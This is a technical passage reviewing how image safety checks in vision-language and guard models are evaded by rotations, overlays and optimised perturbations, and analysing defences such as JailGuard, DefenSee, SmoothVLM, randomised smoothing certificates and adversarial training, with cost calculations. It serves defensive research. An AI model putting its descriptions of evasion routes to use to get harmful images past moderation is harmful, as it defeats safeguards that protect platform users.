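Researchers disagree about which kind of test better reflects how people try to get past safety checks. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real adversaries rarely compute gradients. Doing so takes expertise and access to the model, and someone who wants to post a banned picture can more easily rotate it, cover part of it or draw on it. On this view, a benchmark of optimised perturbations tests for a threat that most operators rarely face, and tuning a defence to it may waste effort.

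Some evidence suggests that people trying to defeat image classifiers in practice use simple, visible changes. hCaptcha, which has a strong commercial interest in defeating them, uses simple geometric patterns. Stimberg and colleagues' benchmark, modelled on real attempts to avoid filters, also uses visible changes. However, a moderator is unlikely to notice a barely visible perturbation that succeeds, so records of past evasions will tend to undercount optimised images.

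Kaufmann and colleagues describe their test as more realistic than pixel-limited ones because developers can't know in advance which changes they will meet. They cite advertisers who altered the pixels in their adverts to defeat ad blockers trained on older adverts. Yet they give the search full access to the model, partly to make the adversary as strong as possible and partly because searching without access takes more computation. The variety of changes is realistic for many services, but full access is realistic mainly when the model's weights are public.

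The main reply to Apruzzese and colleagues is that worst-case tests find weaknesses that random changes miss. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, for example, looks fairly robust under random polygons, but optimised polygons can make it fail on almost every image. If a model's weights are public, as they are for many guard models, anyone can compute gradients, and once one person has written software to do this, others can use it.

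The disagreement matters because the two kinds of test favour different models, as Kaufmann and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 models trained in different ways show. The middle column of figures gives results for random versions of the eight core changes, and the last column gives results for optimised versions.

| Training | Unaltered | Random versions | Optimised versions |
|---|---|---|---|
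| Ordinary | 76.1% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial, L2 limit | 56.1% | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| Adversarial, L∞ limit | 54.5% | 40.6% | 10.0% |

The ordinary network did best under random changes and worst under optimised ones. Much of its lead under random changes comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered images. It kept 73% of that accuracy under random changes, while the network trained with an L2 limit kept 77% of its own. This four-point difference is uncertain because comparing accuracies misses images that a network gets wrong before the change and right after it. When Zimmerli and colleagues checked the same shortcut on 36 models and 19 changes, it understated the failure rate by about three points on average.

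These figures make it possible to say how common optimised images would have to be for adversarial training to pay off. If a share q of altered images is optimised against the model and the rest are random, the two networks are equally accurate when

55.2(1 − q) + 1.6q = 43.2(1 − q) + 13.9q

which gives q ≈ 49%. The adversarially trained network is better only if about half or more of the altered images are optimised. A ResNet-50 trained with MixUp scored 59.9% under random versions and 4.8% under optimised ones, which raises the break-even point to 65%. Unaltered images would push it higher still, because the ordinary network leads by 20 points there.

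This calculation supports Apruzzese and colleagues for a service that mostly sees casual alterations. However, it treats every error as equally harmful, and the few people willing to compute perturbations may be the ones with the most harmful material to post. It also assumes that the operator must choose one network. An operator of a closed guard with its own encoder can reasonably give priority to random changes, with several tries per image to imitate persistent users, and use a smaller optimised test to look for hidden weaknesses. If the guard's weights are public, outsiders can compute optimised perturbations against it themselves, so the operator has much less reason to treat the optimised test as secondary.

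## Defences and what they cost

Operators can protect a safety check in four main ways: restoring the image to a standard view, checking several altered copies of it, adding noise in a way that gives a mathematical guarantee, and retraining the model on changed images.

| Defence | Input | Operation | Output | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a standard view | One image | Estimate the orientation and turn the image back | One upright image for the check | Wrong estimates, including on images that were already upright |
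| Checking altered copies | One image | Make several copies and run a model on each | A verdict that combines or compares the results | Errors common to all copies, and extra false alarms |
| Certified smoothing | One image | Add random noise to many copies and count the verdicts | A verdict and the size of change it can withstand | Larger changes |
| Training on changed images | Labelled images or requests | Alter them and update the model's weights | A new model that runs once per image | Changes unlike those in training |

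### Restoring a standard view

Many cameras store an orientation tag in the image file, but someone who rotates an image on purpose can delete the tag. The software then has to determine which way is up from the picture itself.

Correcting rotation can increase the number of wrongly oriented images when most arrive upright. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 images arrive turned, equally often by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The four-copy voting method of Niu and colleagues gave GPT-4o an accuracy of 80% to 88%. At 84%, it would leave 8 of the 50 turned images wrongly oriented and turn 152 of the 950 upright ones. The safety check would receive 160 wrongly oriented images instead of 50. At this accuracy, correction helps only if more than 16% of images arrive turned.

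GPT-5 would do better in this example. Without voting, it recognised all 50 photographs in RotBench's smaller set when they were upright, and named the other orientations correctly about 60% of the time. At those rates, 20 images in the example would still be wrong. But misjudging just over 3% of upright images would cancel the gain, and 50 photographs are too few to rule out that error rate.

For quarter turns, the operator can avoid estimating the orientation at all. If s(x) is the risk score for image x and R turns it by 90 degrees, the check can use the highest of four scores:

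F(x) = max[s(x), s(Rx), s(R²x), s(R³x)]

Rotating the image by a quarter turn first only changes the order of the four scores, so F(Rx) = F(x). If the scores don't vary from run to run, nobody can evade this check with a quarter turn alone. The check takes four runs per image and may raise false alarms, and its guarantee doesn't cover a 30-degree turn.

Other changes are harder to undo. As the jigsaw results showed, models are poor at putting shuffled blocks back in order. The operator would have to work out a translucent shape's opacity and colour before reversing the blending. Even then, at 90% opacity, the reversal would turn a rounding error of half a level into an error of five levels. A generative model could fill in the area under a solid shape, but the result might not match what was covered.

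### JailGuard

In *JAILGUARD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed comparing a model's answers to several altered copies of the same input. They reasoned that small changes often break an attack but barely affect the answer to an ordinary question. They tested the image version on MiniGPT-4, an early open model, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

JailGuard works in five steps:

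1. It makes eight copies of the image and gives each a random rotation, a blur or a reduced range of colours.
2. The model answers the user's question about each copy.
3. JailGuard turns the answers into vectors and computes the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. It rescales each answer's eight similarities to add up to 1, which gives a distribution Qᵢ for answer i.
5. It flags the input if the divergence between any two distributions reaches 0.025, or if the model refused all eight times.

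The divergence is

D(Qᵢ‖Qⱼ) = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) log[Qᵢ(k)/Qⱼ(k)]

JailGuard can flag an input because a single answer differs from the rest. If seven answers are identical and the eighth has a similarity of 0.5 to them, the largest divergence is about 0.13, and JailGuard flags the input. If the similarity is 0.8, the largest divergence is about 0.01, and the input passes.

The test set had 400 image attacks that had already worked on MiniGPT-4 and 600 benign inputs. JailGuard caught 88.25% of the attacks with a precision of 74%. That works out to 353 attacks detected and 124 benign inputs wrongly flagged, about 21% of the benign set. ECSO, a rival method, uses the model to classify whether the input is harmful. It caught 34% of the attacks but flagged only about 5% of the benign inputs.

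JailGuard's reported results probably overstate its performance somewhat. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the mix of changes using 70% of their data, then reported results on all of it. Attacks also made up 40% of the data, and if they made up only 1% of real traffic, 10,000 inputs would produce about 88 detections and 2,050 false alarms.

In a smaller test, increasing the number of copies from 2 to 32 raised the share of image attacks caught from 60% to 100%. But accuracy for most kinds of alteration peaked between 6 and 14 copies, because with more copies benign answers were also more likely to differ by chance. Open-ended requests, such as suggesting names for a group, produce different answers even without an attack. Eight copies increased the model's memory use by about 25% and, if processed together, took one to two seconds.

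The paper's test against an adversary familiar with the defence covered only text. The adversary tried to mislead the part of JailGuard that chooses which sentences to alter most, and detection fell by at most six percentage points. This shows little about images, where an adversary could try to find a perturbation that still works after rotation and blur.

JailGuard is not a general check for harmful images. The model may well describe all eight copies of a violent photograph similarly, which would keep the divergence low. JailGuard would then flag the photograph only if the model refused every time.

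### Successors that avoid altered copies

Later detectors have tried to avoid running a model on many altered copies of an input. *JailDAM* (2025) criticises this approach as slow and instead compares inputs with a memory of unsafe content, which it updates as new variations appear.

*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) turns the image into text. It isolates the foreground, marks the regions a network responds to most and least, and extracts any writing. GPT-4o describes the resulting pictures, and the protected model is prompted to judge the descriptions together with the user's request. With this defence, fewer than 1.7% of attacks succeeded against MiniGPT-4 on MM-SafetyBench, which has 1,680 malicious queries.

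Li and colleagues found that the models they tested refused neutral requests less often when the harm was in a picture than when it was in writing, so it makes sense for DefenSee to use text. But DefenSee works only if the describing model recognises the harmful content. If a rotation or an overlay hides the content from that model, the description will leave it out.

To limit over-refusal, DefenSee skips its checks when an input has a similarity of at least 0.84 to a known benign example and no more than 0.72 to any known malicious one. A harmful input that closely resembles a benign example could therefore go unchecked.

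### SmoothVLM

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), introduced SmoothVLM, a defence against small optimised patches placed on an image. The researchers focused on patches partly because earlier work had shown that faint perturbations spread over the whole image could be countered by cleaning it with a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step.

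SmoothVLM makes several copies of the image, blacks out randomly chosen pixels in each, and runs the model on every copy. A language model then judges from each reply whether the attack succeeded. The system returns one of the replies that received the majority verdict.

If each copy has a probability α of defeating the attack, the probability that at least half of N copies do so is

Σₜ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

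With nine copies and α = 0.8, this gives 98%.

On LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, masking reduced the attacks' success rate to between 0% and 5%. The replies recovered the original image's content in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases. The method needs 10 to 20 runs per image. Sun and colleagues compare this with 100,000 for classic smoothing, but the two methods offer different guarantees. The guarantee for masking assumes, based on experiments, that masking enough of the patch usually breaks the attack.

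SmoothVLM would also need a different judge in practice. In the published definition, the judge compares each reply with the output the attacker wanted, which an operator wouldn't know. A general harm detector could replace that judge, but the detector's errors would then affect the defence too.

Sun and colleagues tested an adversary who knew about the masking and optimised the patch to survive it. Very few of these patches worked, and the search did not reach the loss needed for a successful attack. This is useful evidence, but a better search might have succeeded. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to perturbations spread over the whole image.

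### Random changes and ordinary harmful images

Random masking, rotation and noise can disrupt an optimised perturbation, which depends on precise pixel values, but they can also make a classifier miss an ordinary harmful image. If SmoothVLM masks 20% of pixels, a 14 by 14 pixel patch loses about 39 of its 196 pixels. A person may still recognise the picture easily, but nearly every token the safety check receives is altered. In privacy tests by Baia and colleagues, strong noise raised the share of unclear answers from Phi-3.5-Vision from 7% to 33%.

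Voting can make this problem worse. Suppose a check flags a harmful photograph when it is unaltered but flags only 40% of its masked copies. A majority vote over nine masked copies will flag the photograph only 27% of the time. Voting amplifies whichever verdict is more common across the copies, so it helps against a fragile attack but hurts when the random changes cause most of the errors.

The operator can reduce this risk by keeping the verdict on the original image and using altered copies only to add flags. The copies then can't cause the check to pass an image it would otherwise have flagged, but they can still cause false alarms. Replacing the original verdict with a vote avoids some of those false alarms but removes this protection.

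### The cost of five copies

Take a check that flags 2% of harmless images and misses 20% of harmful ones. The operator runs it on five copies and flags the image if it flags any of them. If errors are independent, the false-alarm rate is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

and the miss rate is

0.2⁵ = 0.032%

If the check always errs on the same images, neither rate changes. The table also shows what happens if the operator requires at least three flags.

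| Rule | False alarms | Missed harmful images | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 2% | 20% | 1 |
| Any of five, independent errors | 9.6% | 0.03% | 5 |
| At least three of five, independent errors | 0.008% | 5.8% | 5 |
| Either five-copy rule, same images always wrong | 2% | 20% | 5 |

Real checks probably fall between these extremes, because some images are harder than others. Suppose the check misses 90% of the copies for 15% of harmful images, and about 7.6% of the copies for the rest. The average miss rate is still 20%, but the chance of missing all five copies is 8.9%, nearly 300 times what it would be if the misses were independent. Most of the remaining misses are the hard images, so adding more copies of the same kind would reduce the misses only slowly.

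Errors on different kinds of copy may be less correlated than errors on five similar copies. For example, a check might detect in an upright copy what it missed in a sideways one. As with the worst-case evasion rate, measuring this overlap requires results for each image.

Checking five copies of each image takes five times as much computation as checking one. Stopping at the first flag saves little, because most images are harmless and the check has to run on nearly all their copies. With a 2% false-alarm rate per copy, a harmless image needs 4.8 runs on average. Running the extra four copies only when the first score is close to the threshold would save more. If that happens for 10% of images, the average is 1.4 runs per image. But this method misses any altered harmful image that the check rates as clearly safe on the first run.

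### What randomised smoothing certifies

Randomised smoothing derives a robustness guarantee from a vote over noisy copies of an image. The system adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, judges many copies, and returns the most common verdict. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy receives this verdict.

If someone changes the image by δ, the noisy copies shift by δ too, but they still overlap heavily with the original ones. In the worst case, the probability of the original verdict falls to

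Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution and ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the change. This stays above one half, so the verdict can't change, as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than the certified radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. On the 224-pixel image used earlier, with values from 0 to 1, a typical rotation had an L2 size of about 116, and covering a 40-pixel symbol had one of about 35. The certificate therefore covers faint changes of any pattern, but these two are far too large. It also doesn't show that the verdict is correct, since a check can be consistently wrong.

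### Certificates for vision-language models

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies pixel certificates to complete vision-language models. The researchers paired LLaVA 1.6 with a second model that judged each reply harmful or harmless. They kept a harmful request fixed, added noise with σ = 0.5 to the image, and counted the verdicts. In most of the plotted examples, the "harmless" verdict received a certificate, but for one request it did not, because most replies were harmful.

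Using 100 noisy copies gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and half the radius from 10,000. The formula gives almost the same ratios when every copy receives the same verdict. At the confidence level used, 100 unanimous copies guarantee a p_A of only 93.3%, while 10,000 guarantee 99.93%. On four A100 graphics processors, ordinary inference took about 1.6 seconds, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took 38 seconds.

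Seferis and colleagues argue that the certificate remains valid as long as the judge's error rate is below one half. They assume in their proof that the judge is equally likely to misjudge harmful and harmless replies. Suppose 55% of the replies are harmful, and the judge labels a fifth of those harmless but never misjudges a harmless reply. It will then label 56% of all replies harmless, and the system could certify the wrong verdict. The judge's error rates on harmful and harmless replies therefore need to be tested separately.

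A year later, Delattre, Wu and colleagues applied the same approach to a guard model, LlavaGuard. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies the model against simultaneous changes to an image and its text. Separate certificates for image and text are not enough, because two changes that are each too small to reverse the verdict may reverse it together.

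The average certified image radius was 3.99 when only the image could change and 3.76 when an adversary could also add one text token. Certifying each image required 10,000 noisy copies of it. On an H100, a fast GPU, the image certificate took about 156 seconds and the full joint image-and-text certificate about 500. At 156 seconds per image, a service that received a million images a day would need about 1,800 H100s running continuously.

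These radii are larger mainly because the guard doesn't need a majority. It returns "unsafe" when the estimated probability of that verdict exceeds a threshold τ of just 0.0046%, and the radius for the image alone becomes

r = σ[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)]

With σ = 1, an image that the guard flags in half of its noisy copies has a radius of 3.91. But the low threshold makes false alarms a concern, because by the paper's confidence calculation, four "unsafe" verdicts in 10,000 are enough to exceed it. Delattre and colleagues checked that Gaussian noise alone did not produce such verdicts in their examples, but they report that smoothing lowered the guard's accuracy on unaltered inputs, mostly because of random changes to the text.

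Coverage was also narrow. The main test used 400 memes that were unsafe only when the guard processed the image and text together, and the average radii come from 100 examples that at least one method could certify. Only 7.5% of MM-SafetyBench samples were unsafe only in combination.

Delattre and colleagues also tested an adversary who knew the noise and optimised the image and text against the smoothed guard. The attack, run on 20 examples, did not break the certificate. The paper reports about 74% "safe" within the certified limits but defines this figure in two conflicting ways. Its conclusion makes sense only if the figure is the average share of noisy copies that the guard judged safe. In that case, a simple majority vote would have passed many of these images, but the very low threshold kept them flagged.

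### Certificates for rotation

To certify a verdict against rotation, the system adds noise to the angle instead of the pixels. It rotates the image by random angles with a standard deviation of σ degrees and takes the most common verdict. If rotating an image twice were exactly the same as rotating it once by the sum of the two angles, the earlier formula would give a radius in degrees. With σ = 10 and p_A = 0.99, the verdict would hold for any rotation of up to 23 degrees. This is far more useful than a pixel radius too small to cover an ordinary rotation.

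Interpolation makes rotation difficult to certify. Turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 5 blurs it slightly differently from turning it by 15, and a valid certificate must allow for this difference. Seferis and colleagues cite work by Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) that extended smoothing to image transformations. Delattre and colleagues mention a 2025 method that certifies multi-sensor systems against geometric changes. But both vision-language studies tested only pixel noise, so they don't show that rotation certificates work at this scale. Solid shapes and shuffled blocks would need separate certificates.

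### Training on changed images

Training moves most of the cost to before the model is in use, since the finished model runs only once per image.

Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, adapted adversarial training to vision-language models in a method they call SafeMLLM, which alternates between two steps. In the first, they hold the model fixed and optimise token vectors placed before and after a harmful request so that the model complies. The vectors in front stand in for an image, which avoids the expense of running the vision encoder. In the second step, they hold these vectors fixed and update the model to refuse. For one request, the loss in the second step is

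L = −log p(r) − λ log S[log p(r) − log p(c)] + L_utility

Here r is a refusal, c is the opening of a compliant reply, and S is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term makes refusal more probable, and the second, weighted by λ, makes refusal more probable than compliance. L_utility is the usual training error on harmless questions about images, and including it discourages the model from refusing everything.

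Yin and colleagues tested SafeMLLM on six models (versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA) against six kinds of attack, some of which had full access to the trained model. They report that it resisted the attacks and remained useful on ordinary questions. By contrast, LLaVA with standard safety fine-tuning withstood an attack that didn't use its gradients but failed against two that did.

These results may not carry over to rotated or partly covered images. SafeMLLM leaves the vision encoder unchanged, so it can't fix an encoder that fails to detect a symbol in a rotated image. Its training vectors also don't come from real images and may be very different from the tokens a rotated photograph produces. The method mainly addresses cases where the model has the information it needs to refuse but still doesn't refuse.

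*Yuvion VL* (2026), from a security team at Alibaba, addresses recognition more directly. It describes moderation models with 8 and 32 billion parameters trained on disguised content, including partly covered items, small text, faint watermarks and altered logos. The team also looks for images the model confuses, groups visually similar safe and unsafe examples, and trains the model to tell them apart. This should help prevent a common side effect of training on disguised content, where the model learns to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm.

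The team reports that the 32-billion-parameter version scored an average of 6.7 points higher on safety tasks than the best closed commercial models tested, including Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.4. These are the developer's own results, partly on internal benchmarks, and the average doesn't show how much the model improved on covered images. The team also collects failures from both evaluations and live use to generate new training examples. This is a sensible way to keep up with new disguises, but scores on the same evaluations will then overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar ones.

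An independent test should use kinds of image change that were left out of training, since in the classifier benchmarks, training on some changes gave limited robustness to others. It should also include altered harmless images to measure over-refusal.

### Checking replies and human review

A text-only check on the model's reply doesn't depend on the image classifier, so it can still detect harmful instructions in the reply if someone rotates an image and the classifier misses it. MLLM-Protector, which Wang, Fok and Thing describe, uses a small detector to find harmful replies and a second model to rewrite them. The full version of ECSO has the answering model judge its own reply. If the reply seems harmful, ECSO replaces the image with a written description and has the model answer again. Because the same model answers and judges, its errors in the two tasks may be related.

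Reply checks also have gaps. A short reply such as "yes, that would work" may be harmful only in combination with the image, which a text-only check doesn't process. Yin and colleagues also warn that general-purpose models used as filters may be inaccurate because their developers didn't design them to detect harmful content. On a platform where people post images for others, there may be no model reply to check.

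Human reviewers can consider an image and its context together, but their time is limited. Suppose a service receives a million images, 1,000 of them harmful. With the error rates used earlier, checking one copy of each image produces 20,780 flags. Checking five copies and flagging the image if any copy is flagged produces about 97,000, assuming independent errors. At 30 seconds per flagged image, review time rises from about 173 hours to 808. The service catches almost 200 more harmful images, with an average of over three hours of extra review for each additional catch.

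Reviewers also disagree, as the UnsafeBench annotators did, and they can't catch images that nobody sends them. Reviewing a random sample of the images that passed would find few misses. In the one-copy example, about 979,000 images pass and 200 of them are harmful, so a sample of 10,000 would contain only about two. Reviewers will probably find more by looking first at user reports and at images whose altered copies received different verdicts. A smaller random sample is still necessary because it can reveal harmful images that pass in every copy.
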